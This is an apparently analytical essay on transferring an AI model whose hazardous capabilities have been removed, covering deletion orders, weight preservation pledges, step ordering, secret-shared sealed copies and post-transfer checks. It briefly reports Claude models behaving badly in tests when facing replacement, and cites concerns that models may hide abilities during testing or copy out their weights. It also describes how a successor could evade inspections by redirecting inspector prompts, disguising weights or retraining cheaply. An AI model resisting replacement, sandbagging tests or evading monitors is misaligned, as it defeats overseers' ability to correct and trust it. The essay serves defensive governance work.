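A holder should therefore claim only that it destroyed every copy it knew of, and describe how it searched for them. Destruction is still worthwhile when it can't be proved complete. A successor that inherits readable checkpoints can use them the same day. If it only suspects that a former employee has a copy, it must first find that person, and it might never succeed.

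### When regulators order a model deleted

American regulators have ordered companies to destroy models before, though for reasons unrelated to weapons. *The Deletion Remedy* (Wilf-Townsend, 2025) traces the practice to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law. In 2019, the FTC ended its investigation of Cambridge Analytica by ordering the company to delete personal information it had unlawfully collected from Facebook users, along with "any algorithms or equations" that came from the information "in whole or in part". The company had used the data to train algorithms for targeting political and commercial advertising.

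Two similar orders followed. In 2021 the FTC accused Everalbum, which ran a photo storage app, of misleading users about whether they could opt out of face recognition and whether it deleted their photos when they closed their accounts. Everalbum had to destroy those photos and the face recognition models it had trained on users' pictures. In 2022 the company formerly called Weight Watchers accepted almost the same terms after the FTC accused it of improperly collecting children's data through a weight-loss app.

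The FTC hadn't always gone this far. When it fined Google in 2019 for collecting children's data on YouTube, it let the company keep the algorithm trained on that data. Commissioner Rohit Chopra objected that a fine wouldn't undo the increase in the algorithm's value. Regulators had realised that deleting the data is not enough if a company keeps a model trained on it.

The FTC usually checks compliance with its orders through reports that the company writes and swears to under penalty of perjury, rather than through technical checks. This may work well on an established company whose executives could go to prison for lying. It is less useful against a company that is about to disappear. An honest executive can also swear that a model is gone without knowing about a copy on somebody's laptop.

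Wilf-Townsend objects that model deletion can be grossly disproportionate. He calls the FTC's wording a "no bad bytes" rule because it requires a company to destroy a model if any part of the training data was unlawful, regardless of how little that data contributed, whether the company knew about it, or what the model is worth. He cites an estimate that Google's Gemini Ultra cost about $191 million to train. Under a literal reading of the rule, a handful of unlawful files could force a company to destroy a model like that. He accepts that the FTC's cases so far were plausibly reasonable, but worries about private lawsuits, where the threat of deletion could turn a small claim into one that endangers the whole company. When he wrote, no statute dealt specifically with model deletion and no court had ruled on it.

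He proposes instead that courts ask how culpable the company was, how deletion would affect each side and outsiders, and whether a narrower remedy would be enough. These questions also make sense for a hazardous model. The possible harm to outsiders is much greater than in a privacy case, which favours destroying the parent model. But keeping a reduced model that passes its tests is the kind of narrower remedy he has in mind, so destroying that model as well would be hard to justify.

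Anyone drafting a deletion order for a handover should be careful about borrowing the FTC's language. An order to destroy the parent model and everything that originated from it "in whole or in part" would usefully cover forgotten checkpoints and fine-tuned versions, but it would also cover the reduced model, which the holder made from the parent. The order should exempt the reduced model by name and specify which tests it must pass.

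### Anthropic's promise to keep its models

Some developers have promised to keep model weights rather than delete them. In November 2025, Anthropic pledged in *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* to keep the weights of all its publicly released models, and of any model put to significant internal use from then on, for at least as long as the company exists. It gave four reasons. Some users are attached to particular models, and researchers can still learn from old ones. In tests, some Claude models had behaved badly when they faced replacement and had no other recourse. The most speculative reason was that models might have preferences or experiences that matter morally.

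Anthropic has gone further for Claude Opus 3, which it retired in January 2026 but kept available to paying users, as it explains in *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3*. It hasn't promised to do the same for its other models.

The original pledge contained no exceptions. As of late November 2026, the current version is in the constitution that Anthropic publishes to describe how Claude should think and behave. It says the company will preserve the weights "except in extreme cases", such as a legal requirement to delete them, and will try to find a way to preserve them even if the company ceases to exist.

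That last promise is awkward for a handover because Anthropic's weights would be at the greatest risk of reaching an untrustworthy owner if the company failed, which is when it has promised to try to preserve them. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Commits To Model Weight Preservation*, welcomes the pledge but sees a risk in tying it to the company's lifetime, and wants others to be ready to take over the weights. This makes sense for preservation, but for a model with hazardous capabilities it means choosing a successor in advance and trusting that successor's security indefinitely.

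Anthropic's pledge to preserve model weights covers models it released or used significantly, so the company could destroy most intermediate checkpoints without breaking it. The pledge also allows exceptions in extreme cases, such as a legal requirement, and a severe danger might also qualify. But the constitution doesn't mention severe danger as an exception, and a company in a hurried sale would be better off with a rule it had already written.

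### Should a dangerous model be an exception?

Soon after the original pledge, Häggström argued in *On model weight preservation* that it should not apply to every model. He thinks Anthropic's reasons together make a considerable case for preservation, but he rejects keeping weights to avoid provoking a model into bad behaviour. He says that if people have to set policy around what might anger an AI, they should never have deployed it.

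Häggström's main argument starts from the weakness of safety tests. A capable model might hide its abilities during testing, and users have often discovered new abilities months after a release. If a company finds that a model it has deployed is extremely dangerous, for instance at building biological weapons, it must be able to shut the model down quickly. If it keeps the weights, an outsider could steal them, or the model or another AI could copy them out. Häggström concludes that keeping them might be unacceptably reckless, and that Anthropic shouldn't have promised to keep model weights if such a situation is plausible.

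The argument is stronger before a handover than in the case he describes, where the company keeps control and can go on guarding the weights. After a handover, someone else will be responsible for them. The welfare argument for preservation is also uncertain. *Model weight preservation*, an essay on digital minds, calls Anthropic's pledge a good precedent but finds the case for its direct benefits weaker and more philosophically difficult than it first appears. Even someone who takes model welfare seriously could reasonably care more about preventing an epidemic.

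One of Häggström's readers suggested a compromise in the comments. The company would keep the dangerous model in a secure facility with no network connection, let safety researchers study it there, and perhaps set a date for permanent deletion.

There are good reasons to want such a copy. Researchers keep finding better attacks on unlearned models, and having the parent model would let them measure more precisely what a new attack restored. A court might need to examine the model to decide whether the holder lied to the buyer about what it removed. If the model is good at finding software flaws, defenders could use it to find and fix them before attackers exploit them.

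The holder can meet some of these needs without keeping the model. A cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint calculated from a file, would let a court confirm that a leaked file was the parent model, but it would no longer match if even one weight had been changed. Detailed test results would answer many of the researchers' questions. Defensive use is the hardest to replace because it needs a working model. The case for keeping a model for defense is stronger for hacking than for biology, where a single theft could be catastrophic.

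If the holder keeps a sealed copy, it can encrypt the weights and split the key. Under a standard method called secret sharing, five custodians could each receive a share. Any three shares would be enough to rebuild the key, but two would reveal nothing about it. The successor must then be unable to coerce more than two custodians, which probably means placing at least three abroad if the successor is a government. Any three custodians could also make the key unrecoverable by destroying their shares, so a deletion date would be enforceable even if one or two custodians refused to cooperate.

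Splitting the key no longer protects the model once the custodians unlock it for somebody to use, because whoever runs the machine may be able to take the decrypted copy. The holder also can't claim to have erased the parent model while the key shares exist, since the shares are the kind of deposited keys that the NIST draft warns about. The holder should probably destroy everything if the model could substantially help somebody make a biological weapon. A sealed copy with a fixed end date is easier to justify if the main danger is hacking, because the copy's value to defenders will fall as they fix the flaws it can find and as other models catch up.

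## The order of the steps

There is no established procedure for the whole sequence, but most of the order follows from which steps need the results of others. The holder needs the parent model to compare with the reduced model, so it can't destroy the parent until that comparison is done. It also has to destroy the parent before control passes, or the successor will get it. The rest of the work has to fit within those limits.

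### Working backwards from the handover

Control passes last, because afterwards the holder can't correct anything without the successor's permission. The holder destroys the parent model just before that. Nobody can reverse this step, so the holder must first finish everything that needs the parent. Outside witnesses need it to confirm what the removal changed, testers need it for comparison, and engineers need it to make the reduced model. Testers have to measure the baseline before the removal, and the holder has to complete the inventory before they do, because they can't measure a version that nobody has found. An inventory goes out of date whenever someone saves another checkpoint, so the holder has to stop copying and training before starting it.

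In forward order, the steps are:

1. Stop copying the weights and training new versions.
2. Take the inventory.
3. Measure the baseline.
4. Make the reduced model.
5. Test it.
6. Have outsiders witness the result.
7. Destroy the parent model and the hazardous data, or put them out of the successor's reach.
8. Transfer control.

South Africa also began by stopping production, but it let inspectors in only after it had melted down the bombs.

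The Chemical Weapons Convention, which bans chemical weapons, requires a freeze similar to the first step. Under the text published by the OPCW, which carries out the treaty's inspections, a state must secure its stores no later than the day it declares them. From then on, it may move weapons out only to destroy them. It may continue ordinary maintenance but may not replace the chemical agent or modify the weapons. A holder could similarly keep serving customers and repairing servers, while approving and recording each new copy that the removal requires. The freeze should also cover deletion, because engineers who tidy up in good faith may erase logs that inspectors will want.

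The next table shows what goes wrong when a holder swaps neighbouring steps.

| Swap | What goes wrong |
|---|---|
| Inventory before the freeze | Staff keep making copies that the inventory doesn't list. |
| Baseline before the inventory | Testers may measure the public version and miss a more capable checkpoint or adapter. |
| Reduced model before the baseline | Engineers don't know how much there is to remove, and the holder can choose tests that it knows the reduced model will pass. |
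| Tests before the reduced model is final | Later training may bring the capability back without anyone noticing. |
| Witnesses before the holder's own tests | Outsiders may spend their limited time on a model that fails an easy check. |
| Destruction before the witnesses | Outsiders have to trust the holder about what the parent could do, and nobody can repeat a failed removal. |
| Transfer before destruction | The successor can copy the parent on its first day and give new orders to the staff responsible for deleting it. |

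The last two swaps are by far the worst, because no later step can repair them. Some other swaps do little harm. The baseline can begin before the inventory is complete, provided engineers have already found the main model. Ideally, witnesses should attend the baseline as well as the final tests. The holder can also start some of the destruction early: once it has recorded the surplus copies of the parent, it can erase all but one or two of them without losing any evidence.

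### Train first, remove last

If the holder wants to improve the model before handing it over, or the buyer asks for extra training on its own documents, that training should come before the final removal. Ordinary fine-tuning reversed most of RMU's effect on Qwen3.5's hazardous biology capability, whereas Jin and colleagues preserved most of REX's effect by removing the hazardous experts only at delivery. If the holder must train the model after the removal, it has to repeat both the removal and the tests.

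A model that was never trained on hazardous material doesn't need to have hazardous capabilities removed at delivery. But it could learn some of what pretraining left out from a few hazardous documents in the post-training data, so engineers should filter that data too and test the finished model.

The test results apply only to the exact file the testers examined. The holder should record the file's cryptographic hash when testing ends, and the buyer should compare it with the hash of the file that arrives. If the hashes differ, the file has changed since the tests. Even a small correction to how the model formats its answers requires testing it again.

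### Finishing with the parent model

Before the holder destroys the parent model, the testers have to be sure they need nothing more from it. Chemical weapons inspectors have a similar problem because the stocks they sample will soon be destroyed. The Chemical Weapons Convention requires at least two laboratories to analyse any sample that leaves the site, and it lets the inspected state keep a portion.

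A holder could have two outside teams separately compare the parent model with the reduced one. Both teams should work on the holder's premises, because sending the parent to two laboratories would create two more copies to destroy. The holder should erase the parent only after both teams confirm in writing that they have finished.

This won't satisfy a successor that distrusts the holder's computers. In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues describe a data centre whose hardware and software both sides have checked, and which can run computations without revealing private inputs. Such a data centre could compare two models without showing the weights to either side. But Harack and colleagues think building this kind of verification system would take a few years of serious effort, which rules it out for any transfer now under negotiation.

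### Hazardous records and early announcements

Some of the records that would convince a court could also help someone rebuild the capability. Hashes, test scores and destruction certificates are fairly safe to keep, but transcripts of successful attacks, the forget set and the models that testers retrained are not. The Convention lets inspectors leave a sealed container of photographs and plans at each site for use on later visits. But after a handover the site may belong to the successor, so the holder would have to leave its sealed records with one of the witnesses instead.

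If a court has ordered the holder to preserve evidence that includes the parent model, the holder needs the court's permission before destroying the model. It should ask during the inventory, because if it waits until the last week, the answer may come after the transfer.

Announcing the plan too early is also risky. An engineer who opposes the plan might take a copy of the weights, and a government that wants the full model might seize it sooner. The freeze should therefore come before the announcement. The Convention similarly requires a state to secure its stores by the time it declares them.

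Complete secrecy isn't realistic, though. A buyer has to know it is paying for a reduced model, and the witnesses have to know early enough to watch the baseline. South Africa's secrecy about its bombs also made people suspicious. A holder could reduce suspicion by giving the witnesses a dated copy of its plan at the start and publishing it once the destruction is complete.

### Deadlines tied to risk

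The Chemical Weapons Convention divides weapons into three categories and sets a different schedule for the most dangerous. The years in this table run from the treaty's entry into force.

| Category | Destruction starts by | Destruction deadlines |
|---|---|---|
| 1: weapons based on the chemicals in the treaty's Schedule 1, such as nerve agents | Year 2 | At least 1% by year 3, 20% by year 5, 45% by year 7 and all by year 10 |
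| 2: weapons based on other chemicals | Year 1 | Equal amounts each year, all by year 5 |
| 3: unfilled munitions and related equipment | Year 1 | Equal amounts each year, all by year 5 |

The most dangerous weapons have the latest deadline. Destroying nerve agent safely requires a special plant, and a state has until the end of the second year to finish testing its first one. The treaty's other reasons for a gradual start include the need to gain experience and to protect each state's security during destruction. A state that can't finish in ten years may ask for an extension, until year 15 at the latest, and must report on its progress every 90 days.

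A slow start and percentage milestones would not suit a model. The holder can destroy an encryption key in a fraction of a second, so it doesn't have to wait for a destruction plant. A state that destroys 45% of its nerve agent has 45% less to use, but a holder that destroys 499 of 500 copies of a model still has the entire capability. The milestones for a model should therefore be based on which kinds of item have been destroyed, not on the share of copies destroyed.

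The plan for Syria, which joined the Convention in 2013 during its civil war, is more useful. In September of that year, the OPCW gave Syria 30 days to submit its full declaration and until 1 November to destroy its equipment for producing chemical weapons and filling munitions. OPCW's *Detailed Requirements for the Destruction of Syrian Chemical Weapons* (2013) then set separate deadlines for taking the chemicals out of the country and for destroying them:

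| Chemicals | Out of Syria by | Destroyed abroad by |
|---|---|---|
| Mustard agent and the key ingredients of other weapons | 31 December 2013 | 31 March 2014 |
| Nearly all the other declared chemicals | 5 February 2014 | 30 June 2014 |

The second group consisted mostly of commodity chemicals, according to the OPCW-UN Joint Mission's *OPCW Executive Council receives destruction plan for Syrian chemical weapons* (2013). The most dangerous chemicals therefore left Syria first and could be safely destroyed later, somewhere else.

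A holder can set two deadlines in the same way. The parent model, old checkpoints and removable modules should be out of the successor's reach before it gets access to any of the holder's systems, because the successor could use them the same day. The forget set and training environments can follow slightly later, since the successor would need time and computing power to use them. If the testers or a court still need the parent model, it can be destroyed after the transfer, provided somebody else guards it until then.

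Syria also missed its deadlines. The United Nations (2014) reports that the authorities postponed removals for two weeks in late March 2014 because of fighting, and that regular shipments resumed only in mid-April, more than two months after the last chemicals should have left. A sale contract can make the transfer conditional on completing each step instead of setting a fixed date. A holder facing a takeover can't impose that condition, so it should deal with the most dangerous items first.

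### A sealed copy with a split key

A third party can hold an encrypted copy of the parent model, with the key split among several custodians, which puts the model out of the successor's reach without destroying it. *Truth, Justice, and Secrecy* (2025), a paper on dividing resources fairly without revealing private preferences, describes secret sharing, the standard way to split a key.

Suppose again that any three of five custodians should be able to open the copy. A computer treats the key as a number, s, and hides it in a random formula:

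f(x) = s + a₁x + a₂x² (mod p)

Here a₁ and a₂ are random numbers, p is a prime number larger than any possible key, and "mod p" means keeping only the remainder after division by p. Each custodian gets one value, from f(1) to f(5). Three values are enough to work out the formula and therefore the key, f(0), but two reveal nothing about the key, because every possible key is consistent with them.

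For a toy example, let p be 17, the key 7, and the two random numbers 3 and 5. The first three shares are then 15, 16 and 10, and their owners can recover the key:

3 × 15 − 3 × 16 + 10 = 7

Each share of a 128-bit key is about 16 bytes, so the holder can send shares abroad in seconds, however large the model is.

The custodians can't tell from the encrypted file whether it contains the parent model or random data. Before the holder splits the key, a witness should decrypt the file and check that its hash matches that of the model the testers examined. The holder then has to erase the key and every unencrypted copy. If it secretly keeps the key, the custodians can't find out.

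Requiring more custodians to cooperate makes the copy harder to steal but easier to lose. *IACR Nullifies Election Because of Lost Decryption Key* (Schneier, 2025) describes such a loss at the International Association for Cryptologic Research, a society of professional cryptographers. Three trustees each held part of the key to the society's election results, and decrypting them required all three parts. One trustee lost his part, so the results were permanently unreadable and the society had to rerun the election. According to heise online's *WTF*, the society had considered collusion between trustees a much greater risk than locking itself out. For the new election, it required only two of the three parts.

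To compare these arrangements, assume that each custodian has a 10% chance of losing their share and a 10% chance of giving it to the successor, and that the custodians act independently.

| Shares needed | Chance that the copy can still be opened | Chance that the successor can open it |
|---|---|---|
| 3 of 3 | 73% | 0.1% |
| 2 of 3 | 97% | 2.8% |
| 3 of 5 | 99% | 0.9% |

Three of five custodians is better than two of three in both respects. The figures are only illustrative, and the weakest assumption is that the custodians are independent, because a government that can coerce one can probably coerce every other custodian in the same country.

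A successor that buys the whole company may acquire its rights to the sealed copy and sue the custodians for the key. In the Syrian case, the OPCW decided that Syria would own its chemical weapons until they were destroyed, but would give up possession, jurisdiction and control once they left the country. The OPCW specified that this decision set no precedent, so a holder would need to separate ownership from control in the contract of sale.

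The most serious weakness is that whoever runs the decrypted model may be able to copy it. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) discusses ways to share control of a model while it is running, such as splitting each weight into shares and computing with the shares, or using secure chips that need a key from every party. The paper lists these as open problems, so a holder can't rely on them yet.

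A simpler idea is to give each party a different part of the network. *Scaling shared model governance via model splitting* (Martic, Leike and colleagues, 2018) measured how much training an attacker would need to replace a missing part, given the rest of the model and the original training data. The difficulty depended more on the type and location of the missing weights than on their number. A custodian with most of the network might therefore be able to rebuild the rest, whereas someone with two shares of a key is no closer to having it. The experiments used image classifiers and game-playing systems, so it is unclear how well the results apply to language models. At least for storage, splitting the key is safer.

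### Two timetables

The next table applies the sequence to a sale planned over 90 days and to a takeover expected in 72 hours. The durations are assumptions, because nobody has published a record of a handover like this. In the sale, the seller has one large parent model and has already tried its removal method on smaller ones. In the takeover, the holder expects to lose its offices and servers, and no court or government has yet ordered it to preserve the model.

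| Step | 90-day sale | 72-hour takeover | Assurance lost in the takeover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freeze | Days 1–2 | Hours 0–2 | Little |
| Inventory | Days 3–16 | Hours 6–60, covering only items that a successor could use at once | The holder may miss stored outputs, training environments and customers' copies |
| Baseline | Days 10–23 | **Dropped**; the holder saves its old test results | Nobody can measure how much the removal took away |
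| Reduced model | Days 24–44, including any training the buyer wants | Hours 2–6, and only if the model already has a removable part; otherwise **dropped** | Without a removable part, the successor gets no model |
| Testing | Days 45–62 | Hours 10–40: questions, compression and brief fine-tuning | Longer training might restore the capability |
| Witnesses | Days 63–76 | One outsider watches the sealing; outside tests **dropped** | Others have to trust the holder's test results |
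| Destruction or sealing | Days 83–88 | Parent sealed by hour 10, other copies erased by hour 60 | A hurried search is more likely to miss a copy |
| Transfer | Day 90 | Hour 72 | – |

The sale has six spare days, from day 77 to day 82, which is not enough to recover from a failed removal. If the reduced model fails its tests on day 62, the holder has 28 days left. Another reduced model would take 53 days, 21 to make and 32 to test, including the outside tests. The holder would have to postpone the sale or keep the weights and offer access through its own servers, and the contract should allow for both.

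Even 90 days is probably too short to train a full-sized reference model. Unless the company trained one in advance, the removal will still be unverified on the day of the sale.

In the takeover, the holder seals the parent model before finishing the inventory, which reverses the normal order. Seventy-two hours is only an estimate, and the new owners could arrive on the second day. If the holder spent the first day and a half counting files, the new owners might get the unsealed parent and a nearly complete list of where its copies were. An early arrival does much less damage once the parent is sealed and the ordinary copies are gone. The encrypted file should go to the third party immediately, because the successor could otherwise delete it or hold it until the custodians gave in.

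If the holder has no removable module, handing over no model would be safer than running a quick unlearning method such as RMU. RMU would fit easily into the 72 hours, but the successor's routine fine-tuning could undo the unlearning.

There is also a case for sealing the parent in a takeover even when the holder would have destroyed it in a planned sale. People make more mistakes when they are rushed, and the custodians can later release a sealed model if the takeover proves lawful and the new owners trustworthy, or destroy it if the holder's fears were justified. The holder should still destroy a model that could substantially help someone make a biological weapon.

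A company could recover much of the lost assurance by doing some of the work in advance. If it updated the inventory and repeated the baseline with every major release, it would already have both when a takeover looked likely. It could also choose the custodians and rehearse the sealing on a harmless model. Preparing a tested reduced version would take more work, because every new release would need another one. But without one, a company with no removable module would have nothing safe to hand over at short notice.

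## Checking after the transfer that the capability has not returned

An acceptance test covers only the model file tested, as it was on the day of the test. After the handover, the successor can train that model further, replace it or run other models alongside it, on servers the holder doesn't control. Inspectors can already check for some of this if the successor cooperates, but brief retraining is both the cheapest way to restore a capability and one of the hardest to detect.

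### Four ways a capability can come back

The successor can regain the capability by retraining the reduced model on hazardous material or by distilling the capability from another model. Ordinary fine-tuning can also bring back a suppressed capability by accident. The successor can also find a copy of the parent model that the holder missed, or adopt a different model that has the capability, perhaps one it downloads for free.

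Inspectors who find that a successor has the hazardous capability should work out how it got there before they blame anyone. If a copy survived, the holder's search missed it. If the capability returned quickly after harmless fine-tuning, the holder had only suppressed it. If the successor trained the model on virology papers, the successor is responsible. The successor may also have adopted a different model, which has no bearing on how well the holder removed the capability and which no test of the delivered weights can detect.

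To restore the capability by distillation, the successor would probably need a model without filters, because commercial services filter their answers. That model would most likely be open, and the successor could simply use it instead. Distillation makes more sense if the reduced model reasons better than the open one and lacks only the knowledge. If the successor queries a commercial service, the service's developer may notice before any inspector does, but the number of queries could be small. It took 2.09 million tokens to bring the DETER model's predictions of medical papers up to those of an unfiltered model, which would be about 2,000 answers at 1,000 tokens each.

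The table shows what each check can detect.

| Check | Retraining | Surviving copy | Distillation | Different model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hash of the file in use | Shows a change, but not what changed | Identifies an exact copy of the parent | Shows a change, but not what changed | Shows only that this isn't the delivered file |
| Scheduled retest | Yes, if the inspector sees the retrained model | Yes, if the inspector sees the copy | Yes, if the inspector sees the new model | Yes, if the inspector sees the other model |
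| Test of descent | Shows a link to the delivered model | Shows a link, and may identify the parent | Misses it if the new model started from other weights | Shows that the model is unrelated |
| Records of computation | Only if the training is large | No | Only if the training is large | No, unless the successor trained it |
| Hardware that reports what it runs | Yes, on equipped chips | Yes, on equipped chips | Yes, on equipped chips | Yes, on equipped chips |

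### Fingerprints and retests

If the successor's file has the same hash that the holder recorded at delivery, the successor hasn't changed any weights. No other check gives a clearer result, but most commercial buyers will soon fine-tune the model, which changes the hash. The successor should therefore keep a register of every new version, with its hash, the version it came from and the data used to train it. Harack and colleagues list a model registry as a possible verification mechanism.

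A matching hash shows that the delivered file exists, but not that it is the file being used to answer requests. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a report led by the research organisation RAND, points out that testing the public service misses any use that isn't public. A dishonest operator might also recognise the inspector's prompts or network address and send those requests to a harmless model. Inspectors therefore need access to the weights on the machines that run them.

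A retest should repeat the acceptance test, including the fine-tuning attacks, whenever the successor deploys a substantially retrained version. Retesting an unchanged model is also worthwhile, because researchers may have found better attacks since the handover. Each retest should use new questions, since the successor could train the model to fail the old ones.

Retests at unpredictable times are better than retests on fixed dates. If the successor knows that inspectors come every 90 days, it can restore the capability for 30 days in between with no risk. If each day has a one in 90 chance of a test, the risk over those 30 days is:

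1 − (89 ÷ 90)³⁰ ≈ 28%

Surprise inspections only help if inspectors can reach the servers before anyone swaps the files, and loading a different model may take only minutes. The external auditors that AI companies promised to appoint under the White House accord could do these inspections, since they may already have staff on the premises.

### Testing whether one model descends from another

Fine-tuning usually changes most weights only slightly. An inspector can therefore compare two models by calculating how closely their weights correlate. The correlation will normally be very high between a model and its fine-tuned version, and close to zero between two models that started from different random weights.

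Most removal methods leave the reduced model similar to its parent, so this test cannot distinguish a surviving copy of the parent from an illicitly retrained version of the reduced model. Both will look related to the delivered file. To tell them apart, the inspector will need something from the parent. One untested idea is for the holder, before destroying the parent, to save a sample of perhaps 10,000 of its weights, chosen from those that the removal changed most. Nobody could run a model with so small a sample, but a surviving copy should match it better than the reduced model does.

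A successor could also disguise the relationship without changing the model's answers, by reordering parts of the network or by rescaling the weights as Rosati and colleagues did. A good test can allow for tricks its designers know about, but it can't find a similarity in the weights if the successor distilled the model into a new one that started from random weights.

Research on this problem is at an early stage. In March 2026, Casper and colleagues listed tracing where models come from as an open technical problem in managing open-weight models. They note that these models are often modified and redistributed many times in different countries, which makes it hard to establish who is accountable for a harm. The same could happen to a model that a buyer resells.

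### Why retraining may not show up in computing records

Inspectors can also monitor the successor's chips. Weights and training data take up very little space, but large AI data centres are expensive and use a lot of electricity. An inspector can estimate how much work the chips did in a month and compare it with what the successor declared. Baker and colleagues call this compute accounting, and designed it for projects that use thousands of high-end chips for several months.

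Restoring a capability may take far less. Suppose the reduced model has a trillion parameters, and the successor fine-tunes it on 305 million tokens, as in the main attack in *Deep Ignorance*. The standard approximation from the acceptance tests gives the cost:

6 × 10¹² parameters × 305 million tokens ≈ 1.8 × 10²¹ operations

Suppose the successor also has 10,000 chips, each sustaining 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second. In 30 days they can do:

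10,000 × 4 × 10¹⁴ × 2.6 million seconds ≈ 10²⁵ operations

The retraining would use about 0.018% of the month's capacity, or less than eight minutes of the whole cluster's time. If the inspector measured total use to within 1%, the successor could repeat the retraining more than 50 times without exceeding the margin of error. It could also avoid the monitored cluster and rent 64 similar chips for about 20 hours.

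Thorough removal would make it easier to detect an attempt to recover the capability, because the attempt would take more computation. The filtered models in *Deep Ignorance* resisted that attack well, so full recovery would presumably have taken more computation than the attack used. If it took a hundred times as much, it would occupy the whole cluster for about 13 hours, or 1.8% of the month, and a good measurement might reveal it. The 64 rented chips would need almost three months. However, no method tested so far has been shown to make recovery this difficult in a leading model.

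Inspectors can also check the successor's training records. The successor declares its data, code and intermediate results, and inspectors rerun randomly chosen segments of the training to see whether they get the same weights. If the successor secretly used hazardous data in five of a run's 1,000 segments, inspectors who rerun 50 have about a 23% chance of picking at least one of the five. Baker and colleagues add that a dishonest successor might be able to fake results that pass the rerun, so inspectors would need further tests.

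The report states that its methods could verify a rule about 90% of a leading model's training data but not necessarily a rule about all of it, because a small amount of computation could break the second rule. The methods might also fail to verify a ban on restoring a capability, since equally little computation could break it.

### Six layers of verification

Baker and colleagues describe six largely independent layers, which are ways to check how somebody uses AI chips. The first three rely on technology and the others on people. The table's last column gives their view of whether each layer could reliably monitor small-scale use of a leading model.

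| Layer | What it does | State of development in 2025 | Small-scale use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security features in the chips | Chips record and certify what they run | Limited versions exist, but are probably hackable | Possibly |
| Network taps | Separate devices sample the data passing between chips | Needs suitable devices and methods of analysis | Possibly |
| Analog sensors | Meters record power use and other physical signals | Needs sensors and better models of expected use | Unlikely |
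| Whistleblower programmes | Staff report violations confidentially | Could start soon | Unlikely |
| Interviews | Inspectors question staff and look for inconsistencies | Could start soon | Unlikely |
| National intelligence | Agencies gather evidence without the successor's consent | Already in use elsewhere | Unlikely |

The chip features are the most promising for a handover. Secure boot lets a chip start only with approved system software, and that software could make the chip sign a certificate for every job, stating which model it ran and on what data. Developers have released a limited version of such certificates. A related feature, Confidential Computing, lets an inspector test a model without seeing its weights and keeps the successor from seeing or altering the test. The UK AI Security Institute has tried it in a pilot with Anthropic and OpenMined, a privacy technology nonprofit.

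However, people have repeatedly broken this kind of hardware. Baker and colleagues mention that a graduate student defeated an Intel security module with a laptop in 2020, and that Intel counted 55 vulnerabilities found in 2024 in its own products and AMD's. Engineers usually can't repair a flaw in the chip itself after it leaves the factory. Replacing four million high-end chips at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion. A single successor with 10,000 chips would pay $300 million, which is more realistic but still a lot to add to the price of a model.

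The same features could prevent retraining instead of only reporting it. The holder could deliver the weights encrypted so that only approved chips can decrypt them, and those chips could block unauthorized fine-tuning. This would give the successor something between a copy of the weights and access through the holder's servers. The arrangement would be fragile, because if anyone broke the protection on a single chip, the successor would have an unencrypted copy.

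Whistleblowers, one of the other layers, may be more useful in a company sale than Baker and colleagues judge them to be in general. The engineers who move to the new owner may know exactly what was removed from the model, and would probably notice if it came back. But two or three people could retrain the model to restore it, and they might all be loyal to the new owner.

### What access the successor must grant

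Checking a hash requires little more than read access to the file. A proper retest requires permission to copy the model, turn off its safeguards and fine-tune it. Checking computing records is more intrusive. In Baker and colleagues' scheme, a developer would declare its weights, training code, training data, usage data and how heavily it used its chips. Network taps and sensors would require the successor to let outsiders install equipment in its data centre, and interviews would require it to release staff from confidentiality agreements.

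Few buyers would show all of this to a seller that may become a competitor. Baker and colleagues propose running the checks in a small computing cluster that both sides have secured, and releasing little more than a pass or fail result. This is much like the shared data centre that Harack and colleagues describe. Baker and colleagues still list building such clusters as future work. Until the clusters exist, a neutral evaluator on the successor's premises is probably the best substitute.

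The realistic checks for a handover this year are a register of model hashes, retests by a neutral evaluator, and protection for staff who report violations. All three work with existing technology. They should detect accidental recovery of the capability and careless cheating, but a determined successor could evade them by keeping a second model elsewhere.

### When the successor is a government

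Governments are harder to inspect because they have military secrets and can refuse entry. In their assessment of international agreements on AI, Harack and colleagues judge that states cannot yet verify compliance with rules on the computations inside data centres, but could after five years of serious effort. They also assume that developers will be able to spread training across many small sites, so inspectors would have to check small sites too.

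They are less optimistic about progress on agreements in which one state gives another AI knowledge or resources, which are closer to a handover. They rate these agreements as verifiable only within political limits, and say five years of work wouldn't change that. The recipient can't credibly promise that it won't misuse what it receives, so the sending state has to decide whether it can tolerate the risk. This gives a holder a strong reason to complete the removal before the transfer instead of relying on inspections afterwards.

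Enforcement is also political. If a state breaks an AI agreement, the responses Baker and colleagues list for the other parties include sanctions, export controls, withdrawal of shared benefits and, at the extreme, cyber or physical attacks. After a change of government, the people who removed the capability may be in opposition or in prison, and their successors can repeal any domestic law against restoring it. A treaty is more durable than a domestic law. South Africa joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty under de Klerk and remained bound by it after the ANC took office.

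No existing treaty provides for inspections to check that a removed AI capability has not returned. If states negotiated one, it should treat a refused inspection as a violation in itself. Baker and colleagues note that nuclear inspectors can already presume the worst when a state won't cooperate.

### Europe's one-third rule

The EU's AI Act places duties on the provider of a general-purpose model, normally whoever develops it and puts it on the market. Providers of the most capable models must evaluate them, reduce serious risks, report incidents and protect the weights. These duties would be very useful after a handover if they applied to the right party.

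The provider's legal duties may stay with the seller after the transfer. Under guidelines from the European Commission (2025), copying a model onto a customer's own computers can count as placing it on the EU market, and the developer that first supplies it there is the provider. A seller that transfers weights to a European company might therefore remain responsible for a model it no longer controls. If the seller supplies the model outside the EU and clearly rules out its use in the EU, a buyer that later builds it into a product for the European market becomes the provider instead. A public authority can also be a provider, but a ministry that uses an inherited model only for its own purposes might not count as supplying it commercially.

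A successor that modifies the model can also become a provider. The European Commission's *General FAQ* says this happens only in exceptional circumstances, when the modification uses more than a third of the original training computation. For a model trained with 10²⁶ operations, the threshold would be about 3.3 × 10²⁵ operations. The retraining in the earlier example would use about 1/18,000 of that threshold.

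If the successor doesn't know the original figure and can't estimate it, the threshold for the most capable models is a third of 10²⁵ operations, according to Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked 27*. That is still about 1,800 times the computation in the example. Even above the threshold, the new provider's duties cover only its modification. Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025) explains that later training by the original provider always counts as part of the same model's lifecycle, so under the rule the holder's own removal work doesn't create a new model either.

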